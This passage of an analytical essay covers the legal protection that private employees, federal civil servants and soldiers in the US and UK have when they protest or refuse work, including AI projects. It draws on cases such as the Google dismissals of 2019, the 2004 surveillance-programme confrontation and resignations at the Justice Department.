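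Finally, suppose the company sends them to do the tuning at a site that an armed group is shelling, and they walk out because they fear being killed. They are now protesting about their own working conditions, like the machine-shop workers in the 1962 case. If they have objective evidence of abnormal danger, their walkout doesn't count as a strike under another section of the Act, which should also protect them from permanent replacement.

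Employees might be able to refuse a single dangerous task and keep working elsewhere. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a federal safety rule that protects such a refusal when someone reasonably fears death or serious injury and has no time to try a less drastic remedy. The case involved two men who had refused to step onto a wire screen after a colleague fell through it to his death.

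| What the researchers do | Aim covered by Section 7? | Method protected? | Can the company fire them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the surveillance project but do other work | No | No | Yes |
| Stop all work over the surveillance project | Probably not | Yes, if the aim is covered | Probably |
| Stop work because the site is dangerous | Yes | Yes | No |

The company could end the safety dispute by moving the work to an ordinary office. The researchers would then lose their legal protection, even though the model's effect on the protesters would be the same.

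### Google's dismissals of 2019

A dispute at Google nearly tested how far Section 7 protects this kind of protest. In summer 2019, Rebecca Rivers, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman helped write a petition asking Google not to work for US border and immigration agencies. About 1,500 colleagues signed it, according to Engadget's *NLRB expands its Google complaint for alleged retaliatory dismissals* (2021). Google fired all three that November, along with another activist, Laurence Berland. In December it fired Kathryn Spiers, who had written a pop-up message telling colleagues about their labour rights.

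A year later the Board's general counsel, Peter Robb, a Trump appointee, accused Google of illegally firing Berland and Spiers but rejected the claims of the three petitioners. Their lawyer said the agency had concluded that the law did not protect protests against work for the border agency. Bloomberg's *Biden Labor Board Counsel Revives Google Illegal Firing Claims* reports that President Biden's acting general counsel, Peter Sung Ohr, reversed Robb's rejection of those claims in May 2021 and wrote that Google had "arguably violated" the law, which had not changed in between.

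When the trial opened that August, Google maintained that it had fired the three for accessing confidential information. Its lawyer added that dismissing them "for protesting their choice of customers" would have been lawful anyway, as Data Center Dynamics reported. The judge never ruled on that argument. Berland settled separately in September. The case then stalled over the judge's order that Google release 1,507 documents about its work with a consultancy that advises companies on avoiding unions, according to Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*.

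Google settled with the others in March 2022 on undisclosed terms. In *Today's News & Commentary*, Masmoudi (2022) quotes Spiers as saying that Google can fire anyone if it is willing to fight in court, and that "there is no real recourse".

Crain thinks Google would "undoubtedly have prevailed" if the employees had not also been organising a union. Crain is probably right, given how the Board and the courts have treated nurses and reporters. Staff who protest about a contract are therefore somewhat safer if they are also campaigning over their own working conditions.

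### The labour board in late 2026

Changfong-Hagen notes in *Don't Be Evil* that the Board generally favours management under Republican presidents and employees under Democratic ones. It is now moving towards management. After President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member, in January 2025, the Board spent nearly a year with too few members to decide cases. It regained a quorum in January 2026, and James Macy's arrival on 17 August gave Republicans a three-to-one majority.

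The Board traditionally overturns a precedent only with three votes, which the Republicans now have. *Labor Board Set to Overturn Pro-Worker Decisions* (2026), by the union UE, cites a count of 28 decisions that the Republican members had marked for review. The terms of all four Board members run until at least December 2027, according to Frantz Ward's *With Recent NLRB Confirmations, the Table Is Set for Reconsideration* (2026).

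Carey (2026), the Board's general counsel, lists *Miller Plastic* in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* among the decisions she wants the Board to revisit. A return to the *Alstate* approach would mostly hurt employees who speak up alone at a meeting, since a petition with many signers would still count as concerted activity.

On 23 September the Board also overturned a 2023 rule that had given employees some protection for misconduct during a protest. Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026) reports that the Board did so mostly on procedural grounds. Under the restored approach, an employer can punish such misconduct if it would have punished the same behaviour in any other setting.

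Neither change much affects people whose objection to a contract already fell outside the Act, but this Board is very unlikely to extend the Act's protection to them. In October the Supreme Court declined to hear Wilcox's appeal, so her dismissal stands. Employees who protest against the administration's own AI contracts would therefore be asking for help from officials whom the president can probably remove.

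### Crain's case for treating a mission as a working condition

Crain argues that the Board could protect some ethical protests without waiting for Congress. Companies advertise a social mission to attract staff, and some people accept lower pay to work for a cause. The Board already treats staff discounts, cheap meals and free coffee as benefits employers must bargain over. In Crain's view, a company that abandons its declared mission has in effect cut its employees' pay, so a protest against the change concerns their own interests.

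Crain's other argument for protection is based on health and safety. It concerns "moral injury", the harm people suffer when an authority makes them act against their deepest values. Researchers first described it in war veterans and later in nurses and teachers. Crain thinks Google staff who had believed in the motto "don't be evil" suffered it when they learned that their work would help with drone targeting.

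The proposal has an obvious gap, which Crain accepts, because a company can change its mission. Google's published promise not to build AI for weapons might have helped objectors until February 2025, when Google deleted it, but not those who signed the letter in April 2026. Employers might also respond by promising less. A vague mission is hardly better than none. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can argue that almost any contract is consistent with making AGI benefit humanity. Researchers who earn millions of dollars a year would also struggle to show that they had accepted low pay for a cause.

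Courts could also object that employees were trying to run the business, or that the company has its own free-speech right to control its public message. Crain replies that staff who hold a company to its stated mission are not trying to change its direction. Her argument is persuasive for a petition about a broken promise, but less so for a demand to cancel a particular contract. Her proposal would leave the partial-strike rule in place, so engineers who refused one project could still lose their jobs.

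### The United Kingdom

British employers need a fair reason to dismiss anyone with at least two years' service, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. Refusing a reasonable instruction can be a fair reason, so the rule protects someone who signs a petition better than someone who refuses work.

The Central Arbitration Committee can also force an employer to recognise a union that has majority support, which is what the unions at DeepMind are seeking. But compulsory recognition requires the employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could still refuse to discuss military contracts after losing a recognition ballot.

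A British union that calls a strike is asking its members to break their contracts. Parliament has given unions immunity from being sued by the employer for this, but only if they first hold a ballot and the dispute is wholly or mainly about employment matters, such as terms and conditions or how work is divided. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union planned to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because it was not about employment.

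Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union might have succeeded if it had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. DeepMind staff are demanding something very similar, a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. But a House of Lords judge warned in 1982 that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment just by demanding a new contract term.

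A later case, *P v NASUWT* (2003), is more helpful to the staff. Teachers had refused to teach a disruptive pupil, and the House of Lords held that a dispute over whether they had to was about their terms and conditions. Researchers could likewise argue that their dispute is about what Google may require them to work on, rather than whom it may sell to, although the teachers were objecting to conditions in their own classrooms. If that argument succeeded and the researchers won a ballot, British law would protect them from dismissal even for refusing a single project, though Google could stop their pay while they refused.

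## What collective action is open to federal employees?

Civilian employees of the US government commit a crime if they strike for any reason. Researchers at a private company who strike over a surveillance contract do not, though the company can probably fire them. Federal employees have stronger protection than most private employees when they individually refuse an illegal order.

### The strike ban

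*Loyalty and striking* (2022), a section of the U.S. Code, bars from federal employment anyone who "participates in a strike, or asserts the right to strike" against the government. Breaking that rule is also a crime, punishable by up to a year and a day in prison (*18 USC 1918*). New employees have 60 days to sign an affidavit that they will not break it (*5 USC 3333*).

In 1969 a federal court struck down the ban on asserting a right to strike, so civil servants may argue for one. Two years later, in *United Federation of Postal Clerks v. Blount*, another panel of the same court upheld the ban on striking itself. The panel understood a strike to mean an actual refusal, together with others, to provide services to one's employer.

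It is unclear whether the ban on strikes by federal employees covers a group that refuses one task but keeps doing the rest of its work. If it does, civil servants who jointly refused to set up a lawful surveillance system could go to prison for a refusal that would only get private engineers fired.

### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 of the government's roughly 17,500 air traffic controllers walked out, demanding higher pay and a shorter working week. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. Most stayed out, and he dismissed more than 11,300 of them. The government prosecuted only a small number but barred the strikers from returning to their old jobs until 1993. The Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA), which oversees federal unions, stripped the controllers' union of its right to represent them.

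The government had prepared to run the towers without the strikers, who seemed to have enormous leverage because a new controller takes years to train. It staffed the towers with supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not struck, and it limited the number of flights. Airlines flew about half their schedule at first and about three-quarters within weeks. Staffing took most of a decade to recover. Reagan accepted that loss because giving in would have encouraged other federal unions to strike.

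An illegal strike can still succeed. In March 1970, about 200,000 postal workers walked out over pay. President Nixon sent troops to sort mail in New York, but they were poor substitutes. The strike ended after eight days, Congress soon raised postal workers' pay, and the government fired nobody for striking. The postal strikers far outnumbered the air traffic controllers who struck in 1981, and the public sympathized with them more because their wages were very low.

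A few employees in critical jobs may be able to put pressure on the government without striking. On 25 January 2019, during a government shutdown that had left air traffic controllers unpaid for weeks, the absence of about ten controllers briefly halted flights into New York's LaGuardia airport. President Trump agreed to end the shutdown that day. The controllers' union denied organising the absences, and Trump was under other pressure to settle, so the absences may only have hastened his decision. Coordinated absences could have violated the strike ban.

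### What federal unions may negotiate

The Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statute of 1978 gives most federal employees the right to join a union and bargain over working conditions. Congress sets most federal pay, so unions mainly negotiate over matters such as schedules, discipline, safety and how staff can take complaints to an independent arbitrator.

The statute leaves decisions about an agency's mission, budget and work assignments to management. An agency may bargain over the technology its staff use but doesn't have to. A federal union therefore has no more power than a private one to veto an AI project. It can still help staff find out who shares their objections and pay for lawyers if managers punish them.

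Congress excluded the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency by name from the federal collective bargaining law. The president may exclude other agencies if intelligence, investigative or national security work is "a primary function" and bargaining would be inconsistent with national security.

### Executive Order 14251

Every president since 1978 except Joe Biden had used this power, usually for small parts of agencies. On 27 March 2025 President Trump used it to exclude about 40 agencies and subdivisions at once. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Exclusions from the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statutes* (2026) notes that those excluded included the Food and Drug Administration and the Bureau of Land Management, and that the order contained no explanation of what security work they do. A second order in August added others, including the National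 Weather Service. More than a million workers could lose their bargaining rights as a result, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Strips Federal Worker Union Rights as Legal Fights Drag On* (2026).

A White House fact sheet said that some unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda". Unions sued, arguing that the president was punishing them for criticising him and taking him to court. Several district judges blocked the order, but appeals courts suspended most of the early injunctions.

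In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out one of those injunctions, and it reached the same result in an amended ruling in June, *Am. Fed’n of Gov’t Employees v. Trump* (2026). The judges assumed that the unions had made an initial case for retaliation, but found that the president would have issued the order anyway because of his security concerns. By that reasoning, a president who resents a union's opposition to his AI policy could end its bargaining rights if he also had a credible security reason. But the ruling concerned only a temporary injunction, and one judge warned that it might be a poor guide to the final outcome.

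The same court let the unions sue directly without first going to the FLRA. Judges on the appeals court in Washington seemed more sympathetic to the government on this point when they heard three related cases in December 2025. In September 2026 the National Treasury Employees Union argued that a recent FLRA decision showed it could not get a remedy from the agency, as Wagner (2026) reported in *FLRA ruling puts ball back in courts’ court on Trump’s union EOs*.

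Unions that win in court may still struggle to enforce the ruling. On 13 March 2026 a judge in Rhode Island ordered the Department of Veterans Affairs to restore a contract covering about 320,000 employees. The department restored it, then cancelled it again within two weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Veterans’ Affairs Again Nixes Union Pact Despite Court Order* (2026). The judge told the department to undo the second cancellation. By 20 November one of her injunctions was on hold during an appeal. *Judge* (Wagner, 2026) reports that she accused the department of "subverting" the injunction but said she could not modify it.

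Unions at the Defense Department sued in July, and the Bureau of Prisons is appealing rulings that stopped it from ending its union contracts (Wagner, 2026, *Bureau of Prisons appeals rulings blocking termination of union contracts*). The House of Representatives voted in December 2025 to restore bargaining rights, with 20 Republicans in favour, but the bill still needs approval from the Senate and the president. For now the executive order stands, although judges have protected some unions' contracts.

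The unions have already lost money, and members' support is now harder to organise. *NTEU sets deadline for its members to resume paying dues* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the administration has ended bargaining rights for about two-thirds of the National Treasury Employees Union's members and disrupted the union's income from dues.

Even a complete victory for the unions would probably not help the staff of a government AGI project, because a defence or intelligence project would easily meet the statute's test for exclusion. A victory would matter more to the tax, benefits and health officials who might have to use the resulting system on the public.

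British civil servants may generally join unions and strike, but their government has also cited national security to deny some of them these rights. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government banned unions at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, after strikes there. The House of Lords accepted the security argument. The government dismissed 14 employees who refused to give up their union membership, and a new government lifted the ban in 1997.

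### Refusing an illegal order

A federal employee who acts alone has much better protection. After a probationary period, usually one or two years, an agency can dismiss most career staff only for a reason connected to their work. It must normally give 30 days' written notice and let the employee reply. She can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order the agency to reinstate her with back pay. Even if she loses, the delay gives her time to find a lawyer or alert Congress.

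Another law, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), forbids managers to punish an employee for refusing an order that would require her to break the law. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that this protection covered only orders to violate a statute. The case concerned Timothy Rainey, a State Department official who had refused to tell a contractor to rehire a subcontractor because he thought this would violate procurement regulations. Congress responded in 2017 by extending the protection to orders that would violate a rule or regulation.

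An employee who refuses an order still bears the risk of misjudging what is legal. The law protects people who report wrongdoing if they "reasonably" believe it occurred, but the clause on refusing orders has no such wording. An official told to use AI to track protesters might sincerely think the order is unconstitutional and later find that a court disagrees.

The protection does not cover employees of the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI or several other intelligence agencies, or soldiers, who have separate duties under military law. The people most likely to work on a secret AI project are therefore less likely than most federal employees to have it.

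### Speaking as a citizen

The First Amendment restricts the government even as an employer. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court sided with a teacher whose school board had fired him for criticising its spending in a letter to a newspaper. Courts weigh an employee's interest in speaking about public matters against the government's interest in running its services efficiently.

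In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Court held that this protection does not extend to what employees say as part of their official duties. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor, had written a memo to his superiors questioning the accuracy of a sworn statement that police had used to get a search warrant. An official whose job is to test AI systems would likewise have no First Amendment protection for an internal report that a model was unsafe, though whistleblower law may protect the report. She might have some First Amendment protection if she wrote to a newspaper as a citizen, provided she revealed nothing secret.

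These rights don't prevent an agency from acting against employees first and defending its decision later. In summer 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency put about 140 employees on leave after they signed a public letter criticising its leadership, and it later fired several. Some of those fired appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, arguing that the First Amendment protected the letter.

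### Weaker protection for policy posts

In January 2025 President Trump revived a plan from his first term to make it easier to fire career officials who influence policy. His administration estimated that the plan might cover about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the federal workforce. It issued the final rule in February 2026. The president later signed an order removing job protections from certain employees. Law360's *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections* describes the order as the culmination of the plan.

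Officials in these posts are no longer entitled to the usual dismissal procedure or to an appeal to the board. The law that protects employees who refuse illegal orders doesn't cover them either, because it excludes policy-making posts. Agencies must write their own rules against retaliation, but an official who defies her agency then depends on that same agency to enforce them.

The 2025 order does not require these officials to support the president politically, but they must "faithfully implement administration policies to the best of their ability". Officials who write the rules for government use of AI are obvious candidates for such posts. They might be the first to see that a planned use was illegal, and they can now lose their jobs much more quickly for objecting.

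The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears other employees' appeals, has also become less independent. In December 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the president could dismiss its members at will.

### Private and federal employees compared

The table describes ordinary private employees and career civil servants who have finished probation. It leaves out intelligence staff and officials in policy posts.

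| Action | Private employee | Federal civil servant |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Legal, but protected from dismissal mainly when the dispute is about working conditions | A crime |
| Sign a petition | Protected if it concerns working conditions; no First Amendment right against the employer | Some First Amendment protection on public issues, and a legal right to petition Congress |
| Refuse an unlawful task | Many states let an employee sue if fired | Federal law forbids punishment |
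| Refuse a lawful but objectionable task | Usually no protection | Usually no protection, though dismissal takes longer; a joint refusal might count as a strike |
| Resign | Usually at any time | At any time |
| Remedy if punished illegally | Labor board may order reinstatement and back pay; state courts may award damages | Merit Systems Protection Board may order reinstatement and back pay |

A civil servant is better placed than a private employee when an order is clearly illegal, but private employees are better placed to stop a lawful order together.

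### Employees of defence contractors

Workers at defence contractors are private employees, even if everything they make goes to the military. In August 2025 about 3,200 Boeing workers who build fighter jets and weapons around St Louis went on strike over pay and benefits. The strike lasted more than three months, and Boeing began hiring permanent replacements. A civil servant who managed the contract for those jets would have committed a crime by joining the strike.

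Many staff on a government AGI project could work for private contractors, which already run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Contractors' employees may strike over their own working conditions, but if a strike affects a large part of an industry and endangers national safety, the president can ask a court to suspend it for 80 days.

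Contractors' staff who object to how the government uses their work have the same weak protection as other private employees. Those who handle classified information also need a security clearance, so the government can remove them from a project without persuading their employer to fire them.

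## When have government officials stopped an order by threatening to resign?

Federal employees cannot legally strike, but they can resign. Twice since 2000, senior officials have made a president back down by threatening to resign together. In other disputes, officials resigned and their superiors found someone else to carry out the order. The best-known cases all come from the Justice Department.

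| Date | Order | Who objected | How many | Public at the time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1973 | Fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon | The attorney general and his deputy | 2 | Yes | The next official in line fired him that night |
| March 2004 | Continue a secret surveillance programme | The acting attorney general, the FBI director and senior colleagues | About 9, perhaps many more | No | President Bush narrowed the programme and stopped one part for 110 days |
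| January 2021 | Make an official who disputed the election result acting attorney general | The department's leaders and two White House lawyers | Nearly the whole leadership | No | President Trump dropped the plan |
| February 2025 | Drop corruption charges against New York's mayor | Prosecutors in New York and Washington | 7 | Yes | Another prosecutor signed the request, and a judge ended the case |
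| January 2026 | Investigate the widow of a woman whom an immigration officer had killed | Prosecutors in Minnesota and Washington | At least 10 | Yes | The department denied that the case had caused the resignations |

### The Saturday Night Massacre

On 20 October 1973, Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor, who had refused to stop demanding tapes of Nixon's conversations. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would dismiss Cox only for serious misconduct, so he refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Robert Bork, third in line, fired Cox. Bork thought the order was lawful and had considered resigning after carrying it out, but Richardson and Ruckelshaus urged him to stay so that the Justice Department would have a leader.

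The two departures delayed the order by only a few hours, but the public outcry defeated its purpose. Within three days Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes Cox had wanted. Within two weeks there was a new special prosecutor, who later won a Supreme Court ruling for more tapes. Nixon resigned in August 1974.

### A secret surveillance programme

The events of March 2004 are the closest precedent for insiders confronting a secret technical project. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect three kinds of material without court orders: the content of certain international calls and emails, bulk telephone records, and bulk internet records. The records, or metadata, show who contacted whom and when.

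Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days, and the attorney general certified each renewal as lawful. No law required this certification, according to the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, told investigators that it reassured the NSA and the private companies helping with the programme.

In late 2003 two Justice Department lawyers, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, found serious flaws in the legal opinions behind the programme. By March they had concluded that parts of it had no legal basis. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in intensive care, so the decision fell to his deputy, James Comey, who refused to certify the next renewal. On 10 March Bush sent his chief of staff and Gonzales to Ashcroft's hospital bed. Ashcroft told them he shared the legal concerns and that Comey was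 in charge. The next morning Bush renewed the programme anyway, with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's.

The FBI director, Robert Mueller, then drafted a letter by hand at about 1:30 a.m. In it he withdrew the FBI from the programme and said he would have to resign if Bush ordered the bureau to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters. Comey believed that at least five other senior officials were ready to resign, and that Ashcroft probably was too. Comey and Mueller each saw Bush alone on 12 March. Five days later Bush agreed to change the programme.

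The published reports still black out some of the changes, but other records show most of what is missing. Appendices by the NSA Office of the Inspector General show that from 19 March the NSA could intercept content only if it concerned al-Qaeda, its affiliates or another group that the president had determined was in armed conflict with the United States. The earlier wording had covered international terrorism more broadly. Bush also withdrew permission to collect internet metadata in bulk, and the NSA stopped collecting it on 26 March. The NSA continued to intercept content without warrants under the narrower wording, and it continued to collect telephone records in bulk.

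Officials immediately began recreating the lost authority, according to a leaked NSA report quoted in emptywheel's *2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013). On 14 July, the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance approved the collection of internet metadata, 110 days after the collection had stopped. The government had proposed letting only ten analysts search the records, with a senior official approving each search. A judge on the same court later found that the NSA had exceeded the court's limits throughout.

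The government ended the internet programme in 2011 for "operational and resource reasons", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NSA report says internet ‘metadata’ logs were focus of visit to Ashcroft*. Telephone records did not come under court orders until May 2006. In 2008 Congress gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed in the part of the programme he made public.

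The objectors therefore won a firmer legal basis for the surveillance but did not reduce it much. This was roughly what they had asked for, since most of them thought the programme useful.

The threats probably caused the change, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The Justice Department's inspector general, in *2009 Joint IG Report on the PSP Annex Vol. III* (2009), called the prospect of mass resignations "a significant factor" and noted that Gonzales had telephoned Mueller on 16 March to ask whether he would resign. But the inspector general could not interview other key White House officials, and Gonzales later denied that the threats were the reason. Comey also left his meeting with Bush thinking that the president's staff had not fully briefed him on the legal problem, so some of the effect may have come from Bush hearing the argument directly.

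### Three hours in the Oval Office

On 3 January 2021 President Trump considered replacing the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, with Jeffrey Clark, who ran the Justice Department's civil division. Clark wanted to send officials in Georgia a letter casting doubt on Joe Biden's victory there. Rosen and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, told Trump that every assistant attorney general would resign. Two White House lawyers also threatened to quit, including Philbin, who had objected to the surveillance programme in 2004.

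WITF's *Senate report details Trump’s efforts to use DOJ to overturn election results* (2021) says that Trump gave up the idea only at the end of the meeting. According to E&E News, Clark was the only person there who had supported it. Trump also wanted to fire Atlanta's chief federal prosecutor, BJay Pak, who still left under pressure the next day. The threat to resign kept the department out of Trump's effort to overturn the election, but the effort continued until a crowd of his supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January.

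### The New York and Minnesota resignations

In February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered prosecutors in New York to drop corruption charges against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, who led their office, refused and resigned. She wrote that the law did not support dismissal, and she alleged that it was part of an improper trade for Adams's help with immigration enforcement. Bove replied that her oath gave her no discretion to interpret the Constitution against an elected president's policies (OPB, 2025).

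Bove moved the case to Washington. The Week's *Top US prosecutors resign rather than drop Adams case* reports that the two top officials overseeing corruption cases resigned within hours, and three of their deputies followed. A seventh prosecutor, in New York, resigned the next day. By that evening a veteran prosecutor in Washington had signed the request to dismiss the charges, reportedly to protect his colleagues from being fired.

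A federal prosecutor also needs a judge's permission to drop an indictment, as JURIST's *US Attorney resigns over DOJ dismissing NYC mayor Eric Adams corruption case* (2025) explains. The department had asked to be able to refile the charges later, which would have kept Adams under pressure. In April the judge instead dismissed the case permanently, writing that the arrangement "smacks of a bargain". The resignations did not stop the dismissal, but Sassoon's letter helped put her allegation before the court.

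A larger protest came in January 2026, after an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Joe Thompson, a senior prosecutor there, resigned with several colleagues after officials in Washington pushed his office to investigate Good's widow. MPR News (2026) reports that he also objected to state investigators being excluded from the case. CBS News' *At least 6 Minnesota federal prosecutors resign* named six people who had left. At least four leaders of the division in Washington that investigates police killings also resigned, according to PBS News Hour's *DOJ prosecutors resign over handling of ICE investigation* (2026).

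Ford (2026) reports in *Minnesota* that the department denied any link with the shooting. The office nonetheless lost its leading fraud prosecutor. In ABA Journal's *Who left Minnesota US attorney's office*, a former prosecutor points out that prosecutors who leave take with them unwritten judgements about witnesses. Losing those judgements hurts fraud cases as well as the investigation the prosecutors objected to.

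### Why the threats of 2004 and 2021 worked

Seniority was not enough to stop Nixon, who lost the two most senior people in the Justice Department and still had the special prosecutor fired that night. But it did let Comey, Mueller and Rosen make their case to the president privately while they were still in office.

The successful threats were kept secret, while the resignations that failed to stop an order were public. This doesn't show that secrecy works better, because an official whose threat succeeds has no reason to resign and explain why, so disputes are more likely to become public when the threat fails. But a leader facing a private threat can still avoid a scandal by giving way, which Bove could no longer do once Sassoon's letter was public.

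In 2004 it may have mattered that Bush faced an election in eight months. If the attorney general, his deputy and the FBI director had all resigned together, Congress and the press would have asked why, and the dispute was over a secret programme. In 2021 Trump had already lost his election, and Congress would certify the result in less than 72 hours. He had no time to rebuild the department's leadership, and a delay of even a few weeks would have amounted to defeat. The administration that lost seven prosecutors in February 2025 was less than a month old and had years to replace them.

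The duty to certify the programme gave the lawyers in 2004 a reason to examine it and set a date by which the White House needed an answer. They had no veto, since Gonzales could sign instead. The judge in the Adams case had more power because he worked for another branch of government and the Justice Department could not replace him.

A willing successor was available in 1973, 2021 and 2025, and in 2004 Gonzales supplied the missing signature. The cases differ more in how much cooperation the order needed from other people. Firing Cox in 1973 and asking a court to drop a case in 2025 each took one signature. In 2004, the surveillance programme needed the FBI to keep following its leads. In 2021, Clark's letter about the election would have carried little weight if the department's leaders had just resigned over it. Officials seem to have had the most leverage when an order depended on many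 people continuing to cooperate. This explanation fits the cases best, but it rests on only a few of them.

### Officials who stayed

The surveillance programme had run for 29 months before anyone threatened to resign. Ashcroft had certified it about 20 times, relying on the work of one lawyer, John Yoo. By the end of 2003, only five people in the Justice Department knew about it, compared with hundreds of operational staff across the government. Goldsmith advised Ashcroft to certify it in December 2003 and January 2004. According to the declassified *StellarWind IG Report*, he already thought the legal opinions were flawed but had not yet concluded that the programme was illegal.

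The bulk collection of telephone records continued until 2015, when a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. Under Shamrock, an older NSA programme, American telegraph companies spent 30 years giving the agency and its predecessors copies of international telegrams without warrants, until Congress investigated in 1975. There is no public record of a senior official resigning over either programme.

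Other objectors only paused the policies they opposed. In June 2004 Goldsmith withdrew a Justice Department opinion that had defined torture very narrowly, and he resigned at the same time to make the withdrawal harder to reverse. By May 2005 his successors had signed new opinions that again approved waterboarding.

Famous confrontations give a misleading idea of how often officials stop unlawful orders. Suppose officials receive 100 such orders, quietly obey 90 and threaten to resign over the other ten, and five of the threats work. Someone who hears only about the threats will think officials stop half of all unlawful orders, when they stop 5%. Successful objectors also have more reason to tell their stories. Comey and Goldsmith, for example, both described the 2004 confrontation in books.

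Some successes also go unrecorded. A leader may drop a plan because he expects refusals, and nobody outside hears of it. The public learned much of what happened in Ashcroft's hospital room only when Comey testified in 2007. But most people find it easier to stay silent than to risk their careers, so the unrecorded cases probably include many more officials who said nothing than officials who stopped an order.

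The number of officials who leave is also a poor measure of how many are protesting. *What does the DOJ’s post-midterms exodus mean for MAGA?* (Schwartz, 2026) describes prominent Justice Department leaders leaving as Democrats prepared to take over Congress. Their reasons may have been quite different from Sassoon's.

### How much leverage government insiders have

Senior officials have leverage, although government insiders are commonly thought to have none. Comey, Mueller and their colleagues changed a secret programme that the president considered vital, and none of them had to resign. Nearly all of Google's protesters in 2026 achieved less, although they could change jobs much more easily.

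Very few people had this leverage, however, and most of the leading objectors were lawyers. The surveillance programme changed in 2004 because officials whose job was to judge its legality objected, not because of the hundreds of people who ran it. Those officials could object only because the White House had let them see the programme, and Gonzales and the vice president's counsel had resisted telling even Comey. Leaders of a secret AI project could likewise keep the people most likely to object from learning enough to do so.

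The 2004 officials also had a legal objection, which new wording and a court order could satisfy. Staff who thought an AI system was lawful but dangerous would have a much weaker case for demanding that a president stop. Even a clear legal objection works only if the leader minds losing the people who make it. Trump gave way to the Justice Department's leaders in 2021, but four years later his administration accepted seven resignations rather than continue one prosecution.

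## When do soldiers refuse orders, and could anyone stop a nuclear launch?

James Comey and Robert Mueller could threaten to resign in 2004, but most soldiers can't leave until their service releases them. Conscientious objectors can get an early discharge only if they oppose all war, so an objection to one weapon or one campaign doesn't qualify.

Ehren Watada, an Army lieutenant who thought the Iraq war was illegal, tried to resign in 2006. The Army turned him down, and he then refused to deploy. Ford (2017) explains in *When Can a Soldier Disobey an Order?* that the military court would not hear Watada's argument about the war, because judges leave decisions to deploy troops to the president and Congress. The Army eventually discharged him under other than honourable conditions.

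The most senior officers can retire if they object to an order. In *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, Maurer (2026) recounts that the head of US Southern Command took early retirement in 2025 after expressing reservations about missile strikes on boats suspected of smuggling drugs. The strikes continued after he left. Everyone below that level who objects has to refuse while still under military command.

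### The risk of judging wrongly

Articles 90 and 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law that governs US forces, require soldiers to obey lawful orders. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) lists the penalties. A soldier who wilfully disobeys a superior commissioned officer can get five years in prison, or a death sentence in wartime. Failing to obey other orders usually carries a maximum sentence of six months to two years.

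Military courts presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful unless it is "patently illegal", such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who disobeys risks conviction, because a military judge decides afterwards whether the order was lawful. A sincere belief that the order was unlawful is no defence. Michael New, a soldier who refused to wear United Nations insignia in the 1990s, lost his appeal because the judges held that his own reading of the law did not excuse him.

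The Pentagon's manual on the law of war also requires soldiers to refuse "clearly illegal" orders to violate that law. Its examples are orders to fire on shipwrecked people and to kill prisoners. But soldiers don't have to check every order for legal problems, and the duty to refuse is weaker for someone who isn't competent to judge whether an order is legal.

Maurer, who used to advise commanders as an Army lawyer, points out that military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order and no separate offence of obeying one. A soldier who obeys an order to torture a prisoner faces trial for the torture. She can plead that she was following orders unless she knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

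| | The order was lawful | Unlawful, but not obviously | Plainly unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| She obeys | No offence | Obedience is a defence, unless she knew | She is guilty of the crime itself |
| She refuses | Prison, or possibly death in wartime | No offence, if the judge agrees with her | No offence |

A soldier who only suspects that an order is unlawful is safer obeying it, because she has a defence if the order turns out to be unlawful but can go to prison if she refuses and it turns out to be lawful. Civil servants at least have a statute that forbids managers from punishing them for refusing an illegal order.

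Refusing together is even more dangerous. Under Article 94, two soldiers who jointly refuse orders with the intent to override lawful military authority commit mutiny, which can carry the death penalty. Anyone who knows of a mutiny under way and doesn't report it also commits a crime, so a soldier takes a risk even in asking her colleagues whether they would join her. The Supreme Court has upheld rules that forbid soldiers to circulate petitions on a base without their commander's permission. Soldiers therefore mostly can't use letters and pledges to find out who agrees with them, as Google's staff did.

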